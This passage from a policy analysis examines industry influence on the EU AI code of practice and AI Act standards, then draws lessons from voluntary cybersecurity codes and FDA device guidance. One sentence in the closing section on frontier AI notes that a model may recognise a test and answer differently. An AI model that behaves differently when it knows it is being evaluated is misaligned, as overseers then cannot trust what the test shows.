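Companies can also threaten not to sign a voluntary code, whereas they can't opt out of a statute. The threat matters because a code that the leading developers refuse to sign looks like a failure. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan of Meta said that the company would not sign the EU code as it then stood. This threat was weaker than it would have been in Washington, since a company that refuses the EU code keeps its duties under the AI Act. It still had some force, because the Commission badly wanted the big American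 companies to sign.

Firms can also gain when drafters start from what the firms already do. The safety and security framework that the EU code requires is the same kind of document that Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing in 2023. This gave those companies a head start, but their approach was also the best practice available, and standards committees deliberately start from existing practice. A fair check is whether the drafters added requirements of their own, and the EU drafters did, since signatories must also report to the AI Office. Under the White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, each company writes its own minimum standards, and no one is required to add to them.

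### Seventeen interviews about influence

Wei and colleagues studied which of these channels AI companies actually use in the United States. Much of the evidence is private, so in January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews, of 40 to 60 minutes each, with people who watch the process closely. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with researchers, six with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with experts from EU and UK organisations. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

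The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve, which companies were involved and what they wanted. Each expert then saw a table of ways in which industries influence policy and said which ones mattered most for AI. Two members of the team coded the transcripts separately. Six channels came up most often:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which issues officials take up | 15 |
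| Advocacy | Lobbying officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious firms | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that rules would be too weak or absent, the reverse of Stigler's prediction. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, duties that fall on the businesses using a model instead of on its developer, and regulation that amounts to self-regulation. One European expert cited attempts to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power threshold at which a model counts as advanced.

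Although the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were generally suspicious of industry influence, most did not think that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues warn against premature accusations of capture, and their results suggest why such accusations are hard to prove. Carpenter's test requires an account of the public interest, and the experts did not agree on one. Asked what AI regulation was for, they named 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven.

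The counts in the table show how many interviewees mentioned a channel, not how much effect it had. The interviewees were responding to a list the researchers had drawn up, and none of them came from the companies. The researchers left out private threats as less relevant to the United States, so the study provides little evidence about refusing to sign, the lever that matters most for a code of practice. It is good evidence of where informed observers think the pressure is. The amount of pressure is easier to measure. According to figures the study cites, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them.

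*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is much more pessimistic and describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law. The difference may be partly due to timing, since two years of lobbying separate the two studies.

### What changed between the drafts of the EU code

The EU code is a better case for Carpenter's test than anything in the United States because anyone can compare its three published drafts with the final text. The AI Office gave the pen to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and around 1,000 people and organisations could comment. Three of the disputed provisions moved in different ways:

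| Provision | November 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of the riskiest models | Independent experts, as appropriate | Required before release, with exceptions | Outside evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions |
| Risks every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Four; discrimination moved to an optional list | The same four, plus a duty to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights |
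| Copyright in datasets obtained from others | Companies check before they use the data | Reasonable efforts to learn how others collected the data | No measure |

The companies' clearest defeat was on outside assessment. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, complained to *Politico* in February 2025 that the code went beyond the AI Act, and gave third-party testing as an example. Civil-society groups and safety researchers wanted it to be mandatory. The requirement became firmer over the three drafts and stayed in the final version. A company can skip it if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched publicly for 20 working days and found no qualified evaluator. Companies will probably rely on the first exception, which depends on their own judgement of similarity, but it would be odd to call the outcome capture.

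Industry's influence on the list of risks is less clear. By March 2025, the drafters had removed discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights from the compulsory list. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested in a letter to the Commission, which the *Financial Times* reported. The final text kept the short list but required companies to consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they look for further risks. The shorter list suited developers, but it also suited many AI safety researchers, who care most about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and were well represented among the drafters. Industry pressure is therefore one of at least two good explanations for the change, and the later partial reversal suggests that the companies did not control the outcome.

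Copyright comes closest to meeting the test. The drafters weakened the measure on data from third parties and then removed it. Walker had objected to the copyright terms too, so the industry's intent is on record. In March 2025 a coalition of authors, publishers and other rightholders said that having no code would be better than the third draft. It is harder to show that the change went against the public interest. Tracing the origin of billions of web pages collected by others is expensive, and a strict duty might have hurt small developers more than Google. But a company that may not copy a website itself can now buy a dataset from someone who did, and the code doesn't require it to check how the data was collected. That looks like a loss to the public, and it's hard to see who gained besides the developers.

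### The charge of privileged access

In June 2025, Paul Nemitz, a lawyer who spent much of his career at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, made the broadest accusation in *Tech Policy Press*. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argued that American developers had privileged access to the drafting and were using it to dilute the text. In April, two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, had reported that developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while other participants mostly had to vote online for the questions they wanted asked. Bloomberg reported the same month that the American government had also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

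When the Commission published the final code on 10 July, it answered critics only in general terms, describing the text as the work of 13 independent experts with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. That is true but doesn't meet the objection, because a thousand people using a voting app may have less influence than a few people who get a meeting. The Commission could have defended itself better by citing Article 56 of the AI Act, which made developers participants in the drafting and gave civil society only a supporting role. The unequal access was therefore partly the choice of Parliament and the Council.

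The drafters also published nothing between the third draft in March and the final text in July, the longest gap in the process. During that gap, they dropped the measure on third-party data. The public could comment on every version except the final one.

Oueslati's later paper with Gardhouse and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), gives a more mixed picture of the result. It finds that the AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the code requires extensive measures against misuse and for cybersecurity. It also warns that developers' discretion and industry involvement in writing standards could weaken the limits on agents. The code is at most a case of weak capture, because it is stricter than the Act on misuse, even though it is laxer on copyright than its own first draft.

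### Who sits on JTC 21?

JTC 21, which writes the AI Act's standards, has no published drafts of comparable use, so critics have looked at its membership. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) counted 143 members and placed 55% of them with companies or consultancies. Civil society made up 9%, as Euronews (2025) reported. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two. That is at least 13 people, about as many as the whole of civil society:

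9% × 143 ≈ 13

The European Commission disputes this picture. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could be right. The questionnaire came two months after the count and covered the committee's working groups, and its "independents" may include freelance consultants, whom the watchdog would have counted as corporate. Outsiders cannot check this because the questionnaire's results are on the committee's closed online platform. The platform also lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer.

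Headcounts are weak evidence of capture. The Commission reasonably argues that writing technical specifications takes industry expertise and that companies are the main users of the result. It also notes that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group behind EN 18286 and the coming standard on risk management, though leading a working group doesn't mean writing its text. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation, who has taken part in European standard-setting for years, described the process to Corporate Europe Observatory as "market-driven, profit-led".

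The content of the standards would be better evidence of capture than who helped write them. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found, among other problems, that the technical requirements had the wrong level of detail. If the drafts were too vague, that would have suited the companies that have to comply, but committees also produce vague drafts when their members can't agree. The Commission hasn't published the review.

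### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational matters. The Commission answered that it didn't hold them. In July, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September.

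The legal argument for disclosing who writes standards rests on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to the finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory reasoned that if a standard is law, people should know who wrote it. It wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including disclosure of which clients consultants represent.

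The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the rulings do not cover minutes and drafts. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also said that members of expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying this rule to JTC 21 would shut out AI companies altogether.

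The last point is a good reason not to copy the expert-group rules in full, but it doesn't justify hiding affiliations, since a list of employers would exclude nobody and nobody buys such lists. An earlier answer from the European Commission (2025) cited data protection as well as copyright. It advised people who wanted to see the documents to join their national standards body, which is a lot to ask of a journalist.

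In April 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that its reply had clarified how it monitors the committee, but important questions about transparency remained. In the letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had never decided whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. In her decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she credited the Commission with concrete steps. Two days later she announced that she had asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency in the standards bodies' work on AI.

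The outcome clears the Commission of misconduct but does not settle the question of industry capture. The Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC. Their code of conduct bars participants from revealing who another participant works for without consent, unless the official minutes already include it.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Publishing drafts is the safeguard against capture with the most evidence behind it, though that evidence is mixed. In March 2025, a published draft let parliamentarians see that fundamental rights had been dropped from the code's main list of risks, and the final text partly reversed this. Evidence from the United States is less encouraging. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments on them, and found that agencies tended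 to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted but did not do so for other groups. Publishing a draft makes changes visible, which helps outsiders prove capture or rule it out, but companies can read the draft too and have more staff to respond to it.

The case for independent chairs rests mostly on one example. The EU code's chairs kept outside testing in the text despite Google's objections, while the White House accord, which left the details to the companies, gives little detail on what an auditor must test. The two also differ in other ways, above all in the statute behind the code, so comparing them can't show how much the chairs contributed. The Commission also wanted companies to sign the code, and the chairs' independence couldn't change that.

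Funding helps civil society groups attend standards meetings. The Commission pays the four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small firms a total of about €4.2 million a year for work across all areas of standardisation. By its account the consumer group has experts in every JTC 21 working group and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental group, which receives €833,000 of the total, seems mostly to observe. The Commission's evaluation of the system found that these organisations still struggle with long procedures and the cost of taking part. Neither the Commission nor its critics have pointed to a clause in an AI standard that a funded organisation won or lost, so there is no evidence yet that these groups influence the standards.

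There is hardly any direct evidence that disclosing affiliations helps, because JTC 21 has never tried it. Disclosure would take little effort and would have quickly settled the dispute over the committee's make-up, but it wouldn't by itself stop a well-staffed company from getting its way.

None of these measures gives officials an independent source of technical knowledge. Wei and colleagues include one among their main recommendations, along with non-industry funding for AI research and advocacy. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, would instead limit what lawmakers delegate, with a check that new bills do not hand lawmaking to standards bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, suggests that the Commission write common specifications on safety and fundamental rights where technical standards fall short, and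 that a public benchmarking institute take up questions JTC 21 avoids. An institute that could run its own tests would give the AI Office a second opinion when a developer calls a requirement infeasible. But it would have to hire from the same small pool of specialists as the developers, at public-sector salaries.

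## What did voluntary codes achieve in cybersecurity?

Voluntary cybersecurity codes gave lawmakers good text to work from, but companies were slow to follow them. Britain's 2018 code for connected devices became a European standard within two years, and part of it became law within six. Yet in 2025 about three in five of the world's popular device makers lacked one of its most basic measures. The best-known American framework was adopted much more widely, though hardly anyone has measured whether it made its users safer. When the Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own security, auditors repeatedly found basic controls missing.

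### From thirteen guidelines to three duties

Cameras, door locks, toys and other consumer products that connect to the internet are often called the internet of things (IoT). In 2018, many of them still shipped with a shared username and password such as "admin, admin". An attacker who knows the password can take over thousands of devices and use them to flood a website with traffic until it fails.

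David Rogers of the security firm Copper Horse drafted a code with the British government's digital department (DCMS), as he recounts in *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*. The draft came out in March 2018, and the final version, the UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018), followed on 14 October. The final code has 13 guidelines, and the first three were given priority because they promised the largest short-term benefits. Under these three, manufacturers should stop using default passwords, keep software updated, and adopt a vulnerability disclosure policy, which gives people who find a security flaw somewhere to report it.

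The code collected good practice that engineers already knew. DCMS's *Mapping of IoT Security Recommendations, Guidance and Standards* (2018) linked each guideline to documents that industry bodies had published, and ISO already had a standard for handling reports of flaws. ETSI could therefore move quickly, turning the code into a technical specification, TS 103 645, in February 2019 and a full European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The European standard came 20 months after the final code, less than half the time that the AI Act's first standard, EN 18286, took. According to Omdia's *Consumer IoT Device Cybersecurity Standards, Policies, and Certification Schemes 2025*, most national schemes for device security now align with ETSI's principles.

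The British law took longer. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its rules for devices came into force on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code. Only the three priority guidelines became duties, and two of them lost much of their content on the way:

| Subject | 2018 code | Law since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique to each device, with no universal factory default | Unique to each device, or chosen by the user |
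| Reports of flaws | Publish a contact and act on reports in a timely manner | Publish a contact and state when people who report flaws will hear back |
| Updates | Supply timely updates and publish how long they will last | Publish how long updates will last |

An inspector can check compliance with all three duties by examining the device and the manufacturer's published information. The law does not require manufacturers to fix reported flaws or to supply updates for any particular length of time, so a manufacturer that promises three months of updates complies as fully as one that promises ten years. Breaches of the duties, however, can bring fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

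### Did manufacturers follow the code?

Since 2018 Copper Horse has checked every year whether the makers of popular connected devices around the world have a way for researchers to report flaws. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025*, give the whole series:

| Year | Manufacturers with a policy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
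| 2018 | 9.7% | British code published |
| 2019 | 13.3% | ETSI TS 103 645 |
| 2020 | 18.9% | EN 303 645 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | British Act passed |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Survey sample greatly enlarged |
| 2024 | 35.6% | British law in force |
| 2025 | 40.5% | |

While the code was voluntary, adoption rose by about four percentage points a year. The code probably does not explain all of that rise, because ETSI published a standard and pressure from other governments grew during the same years. Four years after the code's publication, almost three quarters of manufacturers had still not adopted one of its cheapest measures.

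The law's effect is hard to judge from the jump in 2024, because part of that jump is a recovery from 2023, when the researchers added many lesser-known manufacturers to the sample. Measured from 2022, the average gain was only about 4.5 points a year, though this probably understates the improvement because the sample grew. Panesar and colleagues conclude that the trend has continued but not accelerated, which they find concerning.

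Better evidence that the law mattered comes from the share of manufacturers that publish both a contact and expected timelines, as the British duty requires. That share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, and reached 28% (136 of 491) in 2025. Some of the new policies cite the British law by name. The survey is worldwide, and many of the firms may not sell in Britain, so it tends to understate the law's effect there.

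Figures from shops are more flattering. The researchers looked up the makers of the most popular devices at large retailers and counted how many had a policy:

| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 73% | 86% |
| Rest of Europe | 61% | 77% |
| US | 45% | 78% |

Britain has the highest figure, and every manufacturer sampled at three British chains (Currys, John Lewis and Argos) had a policy. But the largest rise was in the United States, where no federal law requires makers of consumer devices to have one. British law may have raised the American figure too, because a manufacturer that writes a policy for the British market puts it on a public website. The samples are small and the researchers changed how they drew them, so comparisons between the two years are rough.

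Pressure from business customers seems to have achieved more than either the code or the law. The British law covers only consumer products, yet 44 of 48 makers of connected equipment for companies had a policy. Corporate buyers ask about security before they sign a contract, which few consumers do.

New manufacturers keep lowering the consumer average. Of the 68 that entered the sample in 2025, only 16 had a policy. Home security manufacturers were below average at 33%, compared with 88% of television manufacturers. Panesar and colleagues expect every manufacturer to have a policy in about 2040 at the current pace, but they expect new EU rules to speed up adoption.

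Some companies' policies for reporting security flaws also worked poorly in practice. Tefal's product manuals gave an address for reporting flaws, but it had stopped working by 2025. The fitness company Peloton answered only 11% of reports within the times recommended by the platform that handles them. Some newer policies sit in the legal section of a website, where researchers are unlikely to look, and Panesar and colleagues ask whether companies published them only to meet a requirement.

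Rogers helped write both the code and the survey, so he has an interest in the subject looking important. But the survey is easy to verify, because Copper Horse publishes the data and anyone can check whether a company's website has a policy. The choice of companies affects the result more than his involvement does. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* examined 75 makers of popular devices and found that only 28% lacked an easily found way to report a flaw.

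### An American framework that nobody could fail

In February 2013, President Obama issued an executive order telling NIST to lead the development of a voluntary framework for critical infrastructure, which covers 16 sectors such as banking, electricity and water. NIST published the NIST Cybersecurity Framework a year later. GAO, Congress's audit office, describes how it works in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022).

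The 2014 framework sorted security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. By the time of GAO's review, these contained 23 categories and 108 subcategories. Each subcategory names an outcome, such as staff analysing suspicious events to understand an attacker's target and methods, and cites sections of existing standards that show how to achieve it. An organisation describes its current outcomes in one profile and its goals in another, then works to close the gaps between them.

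Several features help explain why the framework spread without a mandate. It was free, and because its outcomes pointed to existing standards, a company that already followed one could map its existing controls to the framework instead of replacing them. The plain wording also helped technical and non-technical staff talk to each other. Above all, the framework has no pass mark. Each organisation chooses its own targets, so one that achieves only a few of the outcomes can still truthfully claim to use it.

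By October 2021 people had downloaded NIST's Cybersecurity Framework about 1.6 million times, and it was available in seven other languages. Government agencies promoted it and wrote guidance for particular industries. FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure* reports that President Trump made it compulsory for federal agencies in 2017, but that each agency decided how to adopt it. In February 2024 NIST published version 2.0, which added a sixth function, govern, and widened the audience from critical infrastructure to organisations of every kind.

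Downloads are a poor measure of use, and surveys covered only those who chose to respond. In a poll of 145 security experts at 77 energy companies, 71% said they used the framework, alone or with an energy-sector model. Of the 100 small and medium-sized technology businesses that answered a government survey, 63 said they used it. The agencies responsible for food and agriculture surveyed about 350 organisations but got too few responses to be useful.

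As of November 2021, the responsible agencies had determined how far organisations had adopted the NIST framework in only three of the 16 sectors. In defence, they counted contracts and found that about 95% contained a clause requiring the security controls in another NIST publication, which the Pentagon had matched to the framework's functions. The count did not measure whether contractors had implemented those controls.

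Many federal agencies were slow to put the framework into practice even after they were ordered to use it. In May 2018, a year after it became compulsory, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security rated 71 of 96 agencies as at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted its elements. That may reflect how little time they had.

The best evidence of improvement comes from water utilities. The Environmental Protection Agency offered them free assessments based on the framework, and 146 of the 264 eligible utilities took part. At the start they reported carrying out 38% of the recommended activities. After two follow-ups they reported 50%:

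(50 − 38) ÷ 38 ≈ 32% more activities

The utilities had asked for help, worked with advisers and reported their own progress, and there was no comparison group. Part of the gain may therefore come from the advisers or from the kind of utility that volunteers. The agency also didn't measure whether the utilities suffered fewer successful attacks. The agencies responsible for 11 of the 16 sectors couldn't identify any improvement.

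Officials gave GAO several reasons. Organisations don't have to report whether they use a voluntary framework, and the Treasury said it had no power to make banks answer. Security improvements are also hard to measure precisely. Treasury officials said financial firms concentrate on what their regulators require and were unlikely to adopt the framework unless regulators required it. The framework's flexibility made it popular but also left the government without a clear definition of adoption.

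None of this shows that the framework failed, and it did give companies, suppliers and regulators a shared vocabulary, which has value even if nobody can measure it. But after more than seven years, the case that the framework improved security rested mostly on testimony.

### Defence contractors mark their own work

The other NIST publication, SP 800-171, is much stricter. It contains 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical data on weapons. The guidance is not binding by itself, but since October 2016 a clause in Pentagon contracts has required contractors holding such information to follow it. These contractors had specific requirements to meet and could be prosecuted for fraud if they lied about meeting them. For most of the following decade, though, hardly anyone outside the companies checked. Bidders attested that they complied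 or would comply, and if they hadn't yet met a requirement, a plan to meet it was enough.

Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the Pentagon between March 2015 and June 2018, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), and the defence secretary asked for an audit. DoD OIG's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarises the five audits that the department's Inspector General eventually published.

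The five audits, from 2018 to 2023, covered 29 contractors. Four found contractors that didn't enforce strong passwords or multi-factor authentication, four found weaknesses in protecting removable media such as flash drives, and four found that contractors were slow to identify or fix vulnerabilities. In all five, the officials in charge of the contracts had no process for verifying compliance. The auditors made 116 recommendations, and 24 were still open in October 2023, some of them after four years.

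The audits covered only 29 contractors and selected requirements, so they can't show what share of the industry was out of compliance. They do show that some companies holding military data lacked basic controls despite a precise rule and a signed attestation. Meanwhile, the Pentagon put the framework's adoption at 95%.

The government made little use of the False Claims Act to enforce its cybersecurity requirements. Under the Act, a contractor that knowingly misstates its compliance can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each false claim. The Justice Department started an initiative to pursue such cases in October 2021. Two years later, the Inspector General had supported investigations of only five contractors, while the Pentagon had about 183,000 active contracts.

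### Why the Pentagon suspended its certificates

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began in 2019 and finalised in October 2024. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), contractors had to assess themselves under the scheme from 10 November 2025. A year later, those with more sensitive information would need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor to win new contracts.

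There were far too few assessors. The department expected about 80,000 organisations to need the certificate, and by late October 2025 only 431 had one, according to NSF's *Is Your Supply Chain Ready for CMMC Level 2*. By June 2026 the total was about 1,600, with 105 authorised assessors, according to PreVeil, a company that sells compliance software. The calculation is discouraging:

(1,600 − 431) ÷ 8 months ≈ 146 certificates a month

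(80,000 − 1,600) ÷ 146 ≈ 537 months, or about 45 years

The pace would have risen as the deadline approached, but it would have needed to rise enormously. Cost was another obstacle. The government's small business agency put it at up to roughly $593,800 per certification, according to ACRA's *Share Your Comments About CMMC Compliance*.

The Pentagon suspended the requirement on 13 July 2026, four months before it was due to start, saying the policy would drive many suppliers out of the defence industry (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026). A task force received more than 1,100 responses from industry, and over half supported the pause (SC Media, *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback*, 2026). Companies facing an expensive inspection would be expected to favour a delay, but the costs were real, and a small machine shop may well find them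 prohibitive.

Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the Pentagon, disagreed in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, arguing that this was not the moment to loosen the standard. It is too early to know whether the scheme works, since about 2% of the companies that needed a certificate had one when the scheme stopped. The audits are still a good reason to think that self-assessment alone is not enough.

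The 110 requirements remain in force, but the Pentagon now relies on self-assessments and a few assessments by its own staff, so most contractors still vouch for their own compliance ten years after the contract clause became standard. According to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, contractors can still face fraud claims for false attestations, and this risk may have grown now that self-assessment is the main check. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force outlined short- and medium-term reforms in late October.

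### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU regulated more directly through the Cyber Resilience Act, a binding 2024 law that covers nearly all hardware and software sold there. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. The remaining duties, including having a disclosure policy, apply from 11 December 2027.

The Commission asked for supporting standards in February 2025, and the standards bodies published the first on 18 November 2026, two months after the reporting duty began. It sets out general principles for managing security from design to the end of support. The European Commission says more than 30 other standards are in preparation and will contain the detailed requirements for particular products. SC Media UK's *EU cyber resilience act standards move forward* reports that ETSI put drafts for 17 product categories, from routers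 to internet-connected toys, out for public enquiry in August and expected final versions in December 2026.

If ETSI keeps to that schedule, manufacturers of those products will have about a year to adapt. The first standard took 21 months from request to publication, compared with 38 for EN 18286. Familiar subject matter probably shortened the work, but the standard was still published after the first duty took effect.

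A formal standard isn't always stricter than the voluntary code before it. The 2018 code asked manufacturers for a public contact within a proper disclosure policy. A 2025 draft standard on handling vulnerabilities, written for the Act, would let them offer a customer service address as the place to report flaws, which Panesar and colleagues say has been "disastrous" for researchers in the past. The draft may have changed since, but a committee working by consensus can evidently weaken a measure that a few authors were free to make stricter.

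### Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

The lessons apply most directly to model theft, because the EU code's measures for protecting a model's parameters are similar to the SP 800-171 requirements for defence contractors. Inspectors could check many of these measures with existing methods. Some defence contractors didn't enforce strong passwords even when their contracts required it, so it would be unwise to take an AI developer's word that its servers are secure.

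Rules about a model's behaviour are harder to test than the rule on default passwords. To test the password rule, someone can buy two cameras, reset them and see whether they share a password, and the answer will hold for every camera of that type. There is no equivalent test for whether a model would help someone make a weapon, because the same model can answer differently on different attempts or may recognise the test. The British code could also set out practices that engineers had used for years, whereas there were no agreed criteria for acceptable risk when the EU code was written.

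The British code also stayed relevant. Its password rule made as much sense when it became law in 2024 as it had in 2018, so a long wait for legislation may be tolerable for security controls, but tests for dangerous capabilities go out of date much faster.

Frontier AI would need fewer assessments, because only a small number of companies develop such models, compared with the 80,000 suppliers that needed certificates. But few people would be able to evaluate the models, and each evaluation needs much deeper access than an audit of passwords. The Pentagon's main argument for the suspension, that inspections would drive small firms away, hardly applies to these few developers, since $593,800 is a trivial sum for a company that spends billions on training. The timing would also have to change. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has complained that certification concentrates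 too much on a single point in time, and a frontier developer may release several models between three-yearly assessments.

The White House accord of September 2026 most resembles the old system for defence contractors. Its signatories have promised to hire outside auditors, which the contractors didn't have to do. But the signatories have no counterpart to the contractors' 110 requirements, and no contract or fraud statute backs the accord itself. The contractors fell short even with those requirements and that legal backing.

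Frontier AI could easily borrow an inexpensive practice from the device sector: repeating the same assessment every year. Copper Horse has asked the same simple question about manufacturers annually since 2018 and published the answers, so anyone can see that adoption rose slowly and debate why. Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 White House commitments only once. If they or someone else asked the same companies the same 30 questions every year, the public could at least tell whether the companies were improving.

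## What did provisional guidance achieve for medical devices?

Medical device makers in the United States were documenting their products' cybersecurity years before any law expressly required it, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended it in guidance. The guidance was not binding, but makers usually need FDA's permission to sell a device, and FDA's reviewers consider the guidance when they read applications. Congress later turned the core of it into law. The European Union also requires checks before sale for most devices that carry real risk, but when it brought in new device rules in 2021, it had no harmonised standards to support them and too few assessors. It then had to extend old certificates by years.

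### What happens to a maker who ignores guidance

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* explains that makers of class III devices, the riskiest, need premarket approval and must submit full reports of their studies, including clinical data. Most class II devices go through a lighter process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In both processes, the maker must supply the evidence, and FDA can ask for more.

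FDA's device centre received 21,780 submissions in 2025, according to its *CDRH Annual Report 2025* (2025). It aims to decide 95% of 510(k) submissions within 90 "FDA days", which exclude time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. A maker whose submission is incomplete therefore loses sales during the delay.

One maker of heart-diagnosis software sent FDA a submission that mentioned security risks briefly but did not identify the hazards that came with software and a network connection, and FDA rejected it. The maker resubmitted with a full cybersecurity plan and a table linking each risk to a control, and FDA approved the device, according to Reed Smith's *FDA vows to update cybersecurity guidance* (2018). No statute then expressly required such a plan. The maker could have argued that its device was safe without one, but writing the plan was presumably easier.

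### FDA's rules for its own guidance

Under FDA's regulation on writing guidance, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), guidance creates no enforceable duties, and anyone may take a different approach that satisfies the underlying law. FDA may not use words such as "must" or "required" in guidance except to describe a duty that already exists in law. It also may not announce new expectations to the industry through speeches or other informal channels.

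The regulation binds FDA staff more tightly than it binds the industry. Employees may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. A company that follows the guidance can therefore be fairly confident about what the reviewer will accept, although it has no equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity. A company that thinks a reviewer is treating guidance as law can complain to the reviewer's supervisor and then to an ombudsman, but few would want to do so while the same office is reviewing their device.

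FDA normally publishes "Level 1" guidance, which covers new interpretations, significant changes and controversial subjects, as a draft for public comment. "Level 2" guidance, which covers existing practices and minor changes, takes effect at once and is open to comment afterwards. Eurofins, a testing company, complained in 2026 that FDA's device centre had begun to make substantial changes through Level 2. If so, device makers are losing their chance to object before reviewers apply a new expectation.

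Guidance isn't always quick, either. FDA published draft guidance on device cybersecurity in October 2018 and the final version in September 2023. That took 59 months, a year and a half longer than the EU needed for EN 18286, the first AI Act standard, even though FDA didn't need agreement from a committee of national bodies.

### Borrowing standards from other bodies

Guidance often refers device makers to formal standards for technical detail. Since 1997 FDA has had the power to recognise standards written by other bodies, and its public database now lists well over a thousand. A maker can declare that its device conforms to a recognised standard instead of submitting all the underlying test data on that point. FDA can also recognise only part of a standard. Anyone may propose a standard for recognition, and since 2016 the law has given FDA 60 days to respond.

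The Commission took longer than that to cite even EN 18286. FDA is probably faster partly because it recognises existing standards, while the Commission has to check that a standard matches a particular request and law.

FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends that makers submit a report on how they manage security risks. FDA says a report like those described in two documents from AAMI, an American standards body for medical technology, should be enough for that part of the application. Makers can follow the AAMI documents and know roughly what will pass, or use a better method if they have one.

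FDA can also make a standard compulsory. A rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 wrote ISO 13485, the international standard on quality management for devices, into FDA's regulations. The rule names the 2016 edition, so if ISO revises the standard, FDA will have to amend its regulation before the new version becomes binding.

### From nine pages to a statute

FDA issued its first final guidance on cybersecurity in device applications, a nine-page document, in October 2014. A companion on devices already in use followed in 2016. In 2018, the inspector general of FDA's parent department, HHS, examined how reviewers used the 2014 guidance. For the resulting report, *FDA Should Further Integrate Its Review of Cybersecurity Into the Premarket Review*, auditors interviewed staff and read 22 submissions for networked devices that FDA had cleared or approved in 2016.

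FDA reviewers used the guidance as general principles. Submissions often lacked enough information on cybersecurity, but makers almost always satisfied reviewers who asked for more. Neither the checklist FDA used to turn away incomplete submissions nor the template that guided reviewers had an item on cybersecurity, so the questions a maker faced could depend on the reviewer. FDA had fixed both documents by February 2020.

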